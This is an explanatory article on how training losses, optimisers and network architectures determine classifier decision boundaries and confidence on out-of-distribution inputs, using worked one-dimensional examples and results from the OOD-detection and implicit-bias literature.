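# How training objectives shape classifier decision boundaries and confidence far from the training data

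## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident far from its data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class for every input. The list usually has no entry for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier still outputs a probability of cat and a probability of dog, and one of the two may be close to 1. This design assumes that no classes exist beyond those in the training set, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption.

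Overconfidence matters in practice because people use a classifier's probabilities to decide which of its answers to check. It is also slightly odd, since ordinary training does not require confidence on inputs far from the training data. Training minimises a quantity, the training objective, that depends on the training examples. The network's behaviour elsewhere is a by-product of that objective, the output layer and the rest of the architecture.

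### From input to decision

An image enters the network as a list of pixel intensities. Successive layers transform the list, and the activations of the last hidden layer, often a few hundred numbers, are called the features. The output layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The decision is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability. With K classes, the confidence is always at least 1/K, which is 0.1 for a ten-class network.

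The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits above doesn't change the probabilities. Tripling them, to 6, 3 and 0, keeps the decision the same but raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.950.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) still describes as the standard choice. For a single example, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training set, often with an added term such as a penalty on large weights. Plain cross-entropy has no term for kinds of input that are absent from the training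 set.

### Two classes on a line

A one-dimensional example illustrates much of the theory. Suppose each input is a point t on a line and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, with the left-hand class centred at -1 and the right-hand class at +1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favour of the right-hand class are [(t + 1)² - (t - 1)²]/2 = 2t. A linear classifier whose right-hand logit exceeds its left-hand logit by 2t therefore outputs exactly the true class probabilities, with 1/(1 + exp(-2t)) for the right-hand class.

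| t | Density of the data | Probability of the right-hand class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 0.99995 |

The classes overlap so much that even this classifier, the best possible one, gets about 16% of inputs wrong. Only about 16 inputs in a million have t ≥ 5, yet its confidence at t = 5 is 0.99995.

If every input belongs to one of the two classes, 0.99995 is the correct probability and the classifier is not overconfident. But suppose that one input in a thousand belongs to neither class, and that these strays are spread evenly between -10 and 10. At t = 1 they make no visible difference. At t = 5 they make up about 43% of the inputs, so the right-hand label is correct only about 57% of the time. At t = 6 they make up more than 98%, yet the classifier's confidence is even higher. Overconfidence is this gap between the confidence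 and the chance that the label is right, and here it arises entirely because the two-class set-up leaves out inputs that belong to neither class.

### Boundary, confidence and density

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. On the line, it is the single point t = 0. The boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, because logits are linear in the features, but it can curve a lot in pixel space.

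Two classifiers can have the same decision boundary but different confidence on either side of it. Shrinking the logit difference from 2t to 0.2t leaves every decision unchanged but lowers the confidence at t = 5 from 0.99995 to 0.73. Both classifiers have the same accuracy, but the steeper one has lower cross-entropy here because it matches the true probabilities.

The density of the training data, meaning how closely the inputs are packed around a point regardless of their labels, is another separate quantity. In the table, density is highest at t = 0, where confidence is lowest. Thinning out both classes by the same factor over any stretch of the line would not change the correct class probabilities there. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) similarly points out that adding the same constant to all the logits at some input does not change an ordinary classifier's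 output, but would change any density computed from the logits. So class probabilities alone do not determine how common an input is.

### Which inputs count as far?

The literature uses "far from the training data" in several senses, and a result about one need not hold for another.

"Far from its data" most literally refers to distance in input space. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, under a mild condition, the confidence of a common type of network tends to 1 as an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor. However, pixel intensities normally run from 0 to 1, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply inside that range.

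In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use "far" differently, to mean unfamiliar images whose pixels stay within the permitted range, such as a picture of clothing given to a network trained only on handwritten digits. They are less concerned about inputs outside that range, since a simple check would catch them.

An input can also be far from the training data because its class never appeared there. Li and colleagues call this semantic shift. They contrast it with covariate shift, where the input looks different but its label stays valid, as when a cartoon cat replaces a photographed one. High confidence in "cat" is appropriate for the cartoon. An input from a new class may be close to the training data by every other measure. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, the features of the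 dogs heavily overlapped those of the cats.

The point t = 5 is far from the training data only in the literal sense of distance. A point on a line can't contain an unfamiliar pattern, as an image can, and a third class centred at t = 0 would be new even though it lay in the densest part of the data. This is one reason to be cautious about applying conclusions from the line to images.

Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, strictly defines an OOD distribution as one that puts nearly all its mass where the training distribution has practically none. The two Gaussians have some density everywhere on the line, so "far" is a matter of degree there.

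Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD, which resemble it only slightly. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in style. This rule is hard to apply to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect is therefore partly a result of this grouping for ImageNet.

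### Overlapping classes and missing data

A person may be unsure about a label because the classes overlap (aleatoric uncertainty) or because nobody has data about such inputs (epistemic uncertainty). Pearce and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier, which should have aleatoric uncertainty about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing. On the line, the classes overlap at t = 0, so the correct probability there would stay at 0.5 even with a million more examples. At t = 5, the uncertainty is epistemic because almost no examples exist.

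Softmax probabilities handle overlap between classes reasonably well, because the training set contains the conflicting examples and cross-entropy penalises overconfident predictions on them. No such penalty applies where there are no training examples. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty about which known label fits an input and uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Low softmax confidence is direct evidence only of uncertainty about the label.

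Recent work suggests it is too simple to define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind it does not, as textbooks often do. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual scheme contains contradictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric but remains no matter how much data is drawn from the deployment distribution, although a single observation obtained in another way would remove it. Something similar holds for strays on the line. No number of draws from the same two Gaussians would reveal that a third source exists, but one labelled stray would. The terms are still useful for describing overlap and missing data, as long as "epistemic"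 is not taken to mean that a larger training set of the same kind will help.

### Fooling images and the softmax baseline

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) brought the problem to wide attention with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm that started from random images, repeatedly mutated them, and kept those that a trained network classified with the highest confidence. For a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that no human would read as digits but that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where altering pixels one by one gave a median of only about 22% after 20,000 generations. An encoding that favours regular patterns raised the median to 88% after 5,000 generations.

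Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides up the whole input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part the class's examples occupy. An image deep inside that region may then get high confidence without resembling any of the examples. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. This cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12% for ImageNet, but fifteen rounds of retraining did not help for MNIST.

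These images prove that regions of misplaced confidence exist, but because they came from a deliberate search, they are little evidence of how often an ordinary unfamiliar input lands in one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether trained networks were less confident on images from other datasets and on random noise than on familiar inputs. They usually were. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and low softmax confidence has been the baseline for the task ever since.

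### Ranking inputs and measuring confidence

A detector of this kind needs an OOD score, a number that ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are. The baseline uses the confidence with its sign reversed. The most common measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose three ID inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have 0.8 and 0.5. The ID input has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.6 and 0.8), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

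The false positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) is an early example of its use and reports a reduction from 34.7% to 4.3%. In the small case, the detector has to accept all three ID inputs to reach 95%, so it also accepts the OOD input at 0.8 but rejects the one at 0.5, which gives a rate of 50%.

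Papers differ on which inputs they treat as positives, which can confuse a reader comparing them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses ID inputs, as above. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones, which is one in three in the small case. The AUROC is the same either way.

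Mean maximum confidence is the average confidence over a test set, here 0.65 for the two OOD inputs. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the confidence values and not only on their order. Suppose the ID confidences were 0.9999, 0.9998 and 0.992, and the OOD confidences were 0.995 and 0.99. The order would be the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the mean maximum confidence on the OOD inputs would rise above 0.99. A detector with a well-chosen threshold would work as well as before, but anyone who read the confidences as probabilities of being correct would be badly misled.

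Real networks, too, can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and still separate them from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise, yet its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Liu and colleagues show an ID image with a confidence of 1.0 and an OOD image with a confidence of 0.99, which is the right order but a gap of only 0.01. A network can also be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and separate them poorly. Hein and colleagues' network for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, had an average confidence of 0.57 on photographs of house numbers, but its AUROC was only 0.71 because its confidence on familiar images was not much higher, at 0.75. Their MNIST network was more confident on unfamiliar images, averaging 0.65 on pictures of clothing, but had an AUROC of 0.97.

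A detector with a high AUROC can still fail on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro repeated the comparison of digits with clothing using a network that averages over random variations of itself, and scored inputs by the entropy of the predicted probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes). He also obtained an AUROC of 0.97, but the network gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty.

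## Where does a loss put the boundary between known classes?

Suppose three training points lie on a line, with one at -1 from the left-hand class and two at +1 and +9 from the right-hand class. Any boundary between -1 and +1 classifies all three correctly, so where the boundary goes depends on the loss and on the algorithm that minimises it. Cross-entropy and squared error put it in different places.

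### Cross-entropy and the widest margin

For two classes, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-m)), where m is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. This loss falls as m rises, so once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every m and lowers the loss further. No finite weights minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them.

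The boundary's position depends on which examples still affect the gradient. Each example's influence is proportional to the probability the classifier gives the wrong class, 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. If the right-hand logit exceeds the left-hand one by x, this probability is 0.27 for the points at -1 and +1, and 0.0001 for the point at +9. If the difference is 3x, the probabilities are 0.05 and about 2 in a trillion. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and the boundary settles as far from them as it can.

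The margin is the distance from a boundary to the nearest training example. The boundary with the largest margin is called the maximum-margin separator, familiar from support vector machines. For the three points, it is x = 0, with a margin of 1. Moving the point at +9 to +900 would not change this boundary.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this happens for every linearly separable dataset, meaning one that some flat boundary classifies without error. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

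w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example an m of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Since log t grows without limit, the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ, which is the maximum-margin direction. The starting point does not matter. The theorem does need a small constant step size, a loss that falls off exponentially for large m, and an objective with no penalty on large weights. The same team proves a similar result for softmax cross-entropy with more than two classes.

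The theorem also leaves out the constant that an output layer usually adds to each logit. If the constant is included as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent maximises the margin in the enlarged input space. This makes no difference for the three points above, but for two points at -1 and +5, the boundary tends to x = 1 rather than the midpoint, x = 2.

Convergence is very slow. The training loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. A network can therefore have a tiny training loss while its boundary is still moving.

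### Growing weights and rising confidence

For the three points, ŵ = 1, so the logit difference at a fixed x is roughly x log t. The table gives the resulting confidence, ignoring the bounded remainder.

| Steps | Weight | Confidence at x = 0.1 | Confidence at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6.9 | 0.666 | 0.969 |
| A million | 13.8 | 0.799 | 0.999 |
| A trillion | 27.6 | 0.941 | 0.999999 |

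The classifier's confidence at x = 0.1 and x = 0.5, which are not training points, rises only because the weights grow. The same is true at every other point off the boundary. With more than two classes, confidence also rises wherever one logit is strictly the largest, because scaling up all the logits widens the gap between that logit and the others. The leading classes stay tied on the boundary, and the region of low confidence around it narrows.

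Soudry and colleagues saw this in practice in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The predicted probabilities got worse even though the network made fewer mistakes, as one would expect if it became more confident in the mistakes that remained.

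Overlap between the classes can stop the weight from growing. On the line with two Gaussian classes, any large sample contains some examples from the left class far over on the right side, and their loss rises with the weight. Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum at a finite weight, where the logit difference is close to its true value of 2t. But a small sample from overlapping classes can be separable by chance, and almost always is when there are enough dimensions.

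*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses logistic regression with Gaussian inputs that vary in at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and labels drawn at random from a true logistic model. If gradient descent runs to its limit, the expected loss on new data grows without bound, and the mean squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. This overconfidence appears even on inputs from the training distribution. If gradient descent stops at the right time, both the excess loss and the gap shrink to zero as the sample grows. The right time depends on the unknown true weights, so the result doesn't show when to stop in practice.

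Penalizing large weights has a similar effect to stopping training early. Wu and colleagues show that when the two are matched in strength, their weight vectors are within 45 degrees of each other. If the training set is just the points at -1 and +1, and the objective is the average logistic loss plus 0.005w², the weight stops growing at about 3.4, but the confidence at x = 5 is still about 0.99999995.

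### The margin account in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. An L-layer network has this property if it has no added constants and uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Because larger weights inflate every output, Lyu and Li divide the smallest m in the training set by the weight norm to the power L. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The weight norm grows like (log t) to the power 1/L, so the outputs grow like log t, as in the linear case. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only infinitely small steps.

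In experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data. With a step size that grew as the loss shrank, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, so the probability given to a wrong class on any training digit must have been of that order or smaller.

The theorem is weaker than the linear one because it guarantees only that the weights approach a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions). Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, construct a training set on which a randomly initialized two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of approaching a direction that is not even a local maximum of the margin. Fully connected networks without any nonlinearity do reach the global maximum.

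The margin in these theorems is also relative to the size of the weights, so it isn't the distance from an image to the boundary in pixel space. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points out that a network's large margins at the training points can be fragile, meaning that they do not carry over to nearby test points.

Lyu and Li left networks with added constants as an open problem. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, cover these and networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They find the same pattern of growing weights, a converging direction and a rising normalised margin, provided that training first reaches a sufficiently low loss. Their KKT result also requires a smooth network. The theory doesn't cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it excludes standard residual networks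 with batch normalisation and ordinary transformers. The margin account is therefore proved for simplified versions of the networks people use, and applying it to the full networks is an extrapolation.

The optimiser also affects where the boundary goes, because training procedures can differ in how they measure the size of the weights. Suppose the right-hand class has one example at (2, 1), the left-hand class has one at (-2, -1), and the boundary must pass through the origin. The table shows the maximum-margin boundary under three measures of size.

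| Measure of weight size | Boundary | Class of (1, -1.5) | Class of (1, -3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 | right | left |
| Largest absolute weight | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | left | left |
| Sum of absolute weights | x₁ = 0 | right | right |

All three boundaries classify the training examples correctly. They assign different classes to inputs inside wedges that widen with distance from the origin, so the choice of measure matters most for inputs far from the data.

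Ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier produces the result in the Euclidean row. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, produces the one in the middle row. The result in the last row can come from the network's architecture. Vardi and colleagues describe an earlier finding that implies it for a two-layer linear network in which each input has its own path to the output, if training reaches the global optimum.

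Adam adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier theory had found that Adam maximises the "largest absolute weight" margin without this constant and the Euclidean margin with it. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) reconcile these results in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. When the constant is small, the classifier first approaches the solution that maximises the "largest absolute weight" margin, and moves towards the Euclidean one only much later. The delay is polynomial in the inverse of the constant if the step size shrinks more slowly than 1/t, and exponential if it shrinks like 1/t. Many real training runs probably end before the second phase, though the analysis covers only linear classifiers trained on the whole training set at each step.

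Batch size can also change where the boundary goes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean separator when it processes one example at a time. For smooth homogeneous networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, approaches a KKT point for yet another norm. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves imply better performance on new data.

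### Squared error and distant points

Training with squared error fits a function to the labels as numbers, here -1 and +1. The best straight line through the three original points is f(x) = (3x - 2)/21. It crosses zero at x = 2/3, much closer to the right-hand class than the maximum-margin boundary at 0. The fitted values at -1, +1 and +9 are -0.24, 0.05 and 1.19, so the point at +1 is only just on the correct side.

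Squared error penalises an output for overshooting its target. The line f(x) = x has its boundary at 0 and fits the two inner points perfectly, but it gives 9 at the outer point, for a squared error of 64. The logistic loss there would be 0.0001. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto make the same point with a target of 1, where an output of 10 has a larger loss than an output of 0, even though 10 is on the correct side. Least squares flattens the line to limit the overshoot, then shifts the boundary to reduce the errors that the flattening causes.

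If the outer point is at D instead of 9, the boundary is at (D - 1)/(D + 3), which approaches 1 as D grows. With the outer point at 9, shifting the boundary away from zero reduces the total squared error only slightly, from 1.542 for the best line through the origin to 1.524 for the best line overall. The shift can still cause mistakes. Adding a second training point at -1 moves the least-squares boundary to x = 2, which puts the point at +1 on the wrong side.

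This contrast depends on having few dimensions. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) shows that, with Gaussian features and far more features than examples, least squares and the maximum margin can give the same solution. A linear function can then output exactly +1 or -1 for every example, so no distant point overshoots its target. The maximum-margin boundary is also equally close to every example. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) links this to experiments in which deep networks trained with squared error classified about as well as those trained with cross-entropy. The example on the line therefore explains the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to how much the two losses differ in a large network.

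Least squares and cross-entropy can give different scores even where their boundaries coincide. The least-squares weights stop growing at a finite size, while the cross-entropy weights keep growing in the same direction. However, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves that in a minimal attention model, squared error can also send weights to infinity along a maximum-margin direction.

### Regions without an outer edge

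Whether the boundary is at 0 or 2/3, the classifier assigns every point to its right to the right-hand class, including x = 1,000. Neither loss has a term for inputs outside the training set, so neither rewards a second boundary on the far side of the data, which a linear classifier could not produce anyway.

The output layer of a deep network divides feature space in the same way. With several classes, one region can be enclosed by its neighbours, but the regions together cover the whole space, so at least one must extend without limit. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, observes that the output layer classifies an input only by the region it falls in, not by where it lies relative to the convex hull of each class's training examples (the smallest convex shape containing them). That information is available in the features. For a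 CIFAR-10 network, Yousefzadeh found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest hull gave an accuracy of 94.40%, compared with 94.37% for the softmax.

A classifier can be confident outside a curved boundary that encloses one class. If the left-hand Gaussian on the line had a variance of 4 and the right-hand one kept its variance of 1, the best possible classifier would assign only the stretch from about -0.24 to 3.57 to the right-hand class. Beyond 3.57 it would choose the left-hand class again, because the wider distribution has more probability in its tails. At t = 10 it would be almost certain of the left-hand class, although the right-hand centre is closer.

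### A class posterior is not a density

In the original example with equal variances, the best possible classifier has a confidence of 0.99995 at t = 5, where the density of the data is only about 0.00007. The two numbers are compatible because the classifier computes a class posterior, the probability of each class given the input. With equally common classes, this is

P(right | t) = p(t | right) / [p(t | right) + p(t | left)],

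where p(t | right) is the density of the right-hand class at t. Only the ratio of the two class densities matters, and at t = 5 it is about 22,000 to 1. At t = 10 the density of the data has fallen to about 5 × 10 to the power -19, while the ratio has risen to nearly 500 million to 1. A classifier that learned the posterior perfectly would therefore have to become more confident as the data ran out. Neither a better optimiser nor more data from the two classes would change that.

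*On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2021) includes a small experiment with three Gaussian classes. The paper describes the network trained with cross-entropy as a "max-margin predictor" and those trained with its own objectives as a "density estimator".

The first label is reasonable as shorthand, since the cross-entropy network classified its test data perfectly and the classes were presumably separable. Taken literally, it means that a nonlinear network has come close to a limit that even linear classifiers approach very slowly, and a plot of decision regions can't establish that. The label also doesn't describe cross-entropy in general, because cross-entropy recovers the posterior when the classes overlap and the sample is large enough.

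The second label is harder to defend. At least two classes tie on a decision boundary, so confidence there cannot exceed 1/2, whatever the training objective. But a boundary can run through the densest part of the data, as it does at t = 0, so confidence cannot track density in general. Mitros and Mac Namee's objectives also use OOD examples during training, and low confidence around the clusters may only reflect where those examples lay. To justify the label, a score would have to rank inputs by how common they are, even within one cluster.

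## Why do ReLU networks grow more confident with distance?

On the line, the linear classifier's confidence rises with distance because its logit difference, 2t, keeps growing. A deep network's logits can be nonlinear, so its confidence could in principle level off or fall outside the training data. But Hein and colleagues proved that, far enough out in almost any direction, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, so its confidence also rises with distance.

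The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, max and average pooling, and ReLU and leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero). Because the proof uses only the shape of the function that such a network computes, the theorem holds for any training objective, and even for most networks with random weights.

### The argument along a ray

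Once it is settled which ReLU units are on (passing on their weighted sum) and which are off (outputting zero), every layer just computes weighted sums, and so does the whole network. The logits are then an affine function of the input,

f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of input weights, v_k, for each class k, and a holds a constant for each class.

The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

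Multiplying an input x by an ever larger factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by v_k. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ eventually wins, whatever the constants are, and its probability is

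1 / (1 + Σ exp(-α⟨v_k - v_l, x⟩ + a_l - a_k)),

with the sum running over the other classes l. Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as α grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

The last step fails if two classes tie for the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. Classes with different rows tie only for inputs on a flat surface with no thickness, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" x. Classes with identical rows tie throughout the region, so the theorem requires that no region have two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition and point out that a violation affects only inputs in the region where it occurs.

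The condition fails, for example, if every unit in some layer is off throughout an outer region and no residual connection bypasses that layer. The layer's output then doesn't depend on the input, so all the rows of V are zero and the confidence is constant throughout the region. This can easily happen in a very narrow network.

### A network with three hidden units

Suppose the training set has one left-hand example at -1 and one right-hand example at +1, and the right-hand logit exceeds the left-hand one by

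g(x) = 2relu(x) - 2relu(-x) - 3relu(x - 3).

Up to x = 3, the third unit is off and g(x) = 2x, the same as for the linear classifier. Beyond 3, the unit is on and g(x) = 2x - 3(x - 3) = 9 - x.

| x | Logit difference | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -2 | left | 0.881 |
| 1 | 2 | right | 0.881 |
| 3 | 6 | right | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 12 | -3 | left | 0.953 |
| 20 | -11 | left | 0.99998 |

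The network classifies both training points correctly but has a second boundary at x = 9. At x = 20, it gives a probability of 0.99998 to the left-hand class, whose only example is on the other side of the origin. Along the way, confidence climbs to 0.998, falls to 0.5 at the second boundary and then climbs towards 1. The dip is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

Training on these two points by gradient descent on the loss alone would leave the third unit unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output weight is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero at both -1 and +1. The gradients for its incoming weight and its constant are proportional to the slope of the ReLU, which is also zero there. The behaviour beyond x = 3 therefore comes from the initialisation.

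Changing the unit's output weight from -3 to -1 gives g(x) = x + 3 beyond the kink. This removes the second boundary, and confidence in the right-hand class approaches 1 as x grows. Changing the weight to -2 instead gives g(x) = 6 everywhere beyond the kink, so confidence stays at 0.998. This is the case of identical rows. The training loss is the same for all three weights.

A penalty on large weights would affect the unit, because it shrinks weights even when the loss doesn't depend on them. It would eventually remove the second boundary if the loss kept the other weights from shrinking too far. Confidence would still tend to 1, but for the right-hand class. A right-hand training example at x = 12 would also remove the second boundary, because it would switch the unit on and give it a gradient.

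### Why rescaling the logits does not help

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence on familiar data, divides all the logits by a constant T, usually chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. This also divides the gap between the top two logits by T, but a gap that grows linearly along a ray still grows without limit.

With T = 10, the small network's confidence at x = 20 drops from 0.99998 to 0.75, but at x = 119 it is back to 0.99998. Its confidence on the two training points also drops, from 0.881 to 0.55. Letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low fails for a similar reason: the most distant inputs have the highest confidence.

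The training objective can't change the limit either, as long as the rows differ, but it can change how quickly confidence approaches it with distance. If the output weights double, as they may during long training with cross-entropy, the small network reaches a confidence of 0.999 in the left-hand class at about x = 12.5 instead of x = 15.9.

### How far is far enough?

The theorem gives no distance, so Hein and colleagues measured one. They generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest factor, of at least 1, by which they had to multiply each image for an ordinarily trained network to reach 99.9% confidence. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for the other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They trained all the networks with a penalty on large weights. The medians below come from 10,000 trials.

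| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors vary a lot between datasets, but they are all finite, as the theorem predicts. Training against noise raised the factor on three of the four datasets but did not remove the effect. However, most of the scaled images are not valid pictures. A noise image with hundreds of pixels almost always has at least one pixel close to the maximum intensity of 1, so nearly any factor above 1 pushes that pixel out of range.

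The last column addresses this by projecting the scaled images back to valid intensities, with every value above 1 set to 1. Nearly all of them still received more than 95% confidence. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, projection would set about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with darker specks. These are valid images, and confident answers to them are clearly misplaced. But projection takes an image off its ray, so the theorem doesn't predict this result. The images also came from a search for high confidence, so they are closer to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues than to a sample of the images a classifier would receive in use.

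### A classifier that returns to doubt

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits depend on the distance from the input to each training example. With N training examples x_1 to x_N, the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(-γ‖x - x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the examples, α_kl is a learned coefficient and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from every example, all the terms vanish, all the logits approach zero and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

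The theorem also says how far is enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For the training points at -1 and +1, take γ = 1 and let each class have a coefficient of 4 on its own example and 0 on the other. The classifier's confidence on the training points is 0.98, higher than the small ReLU network's. Since A = 8, the condition for ε = 0.01 becomes r ≥ 2.45, so both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 for every x beyond 3.45.

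Cross-entropy would increase these coefficients, as it does the weights of a linear classifier, but doubling both to 8 moves the threshold distance only from 2.45 to 2.59. The same loss therefore leads to opposite behaviour far from the data, depending on the function that turns inputs into logits.

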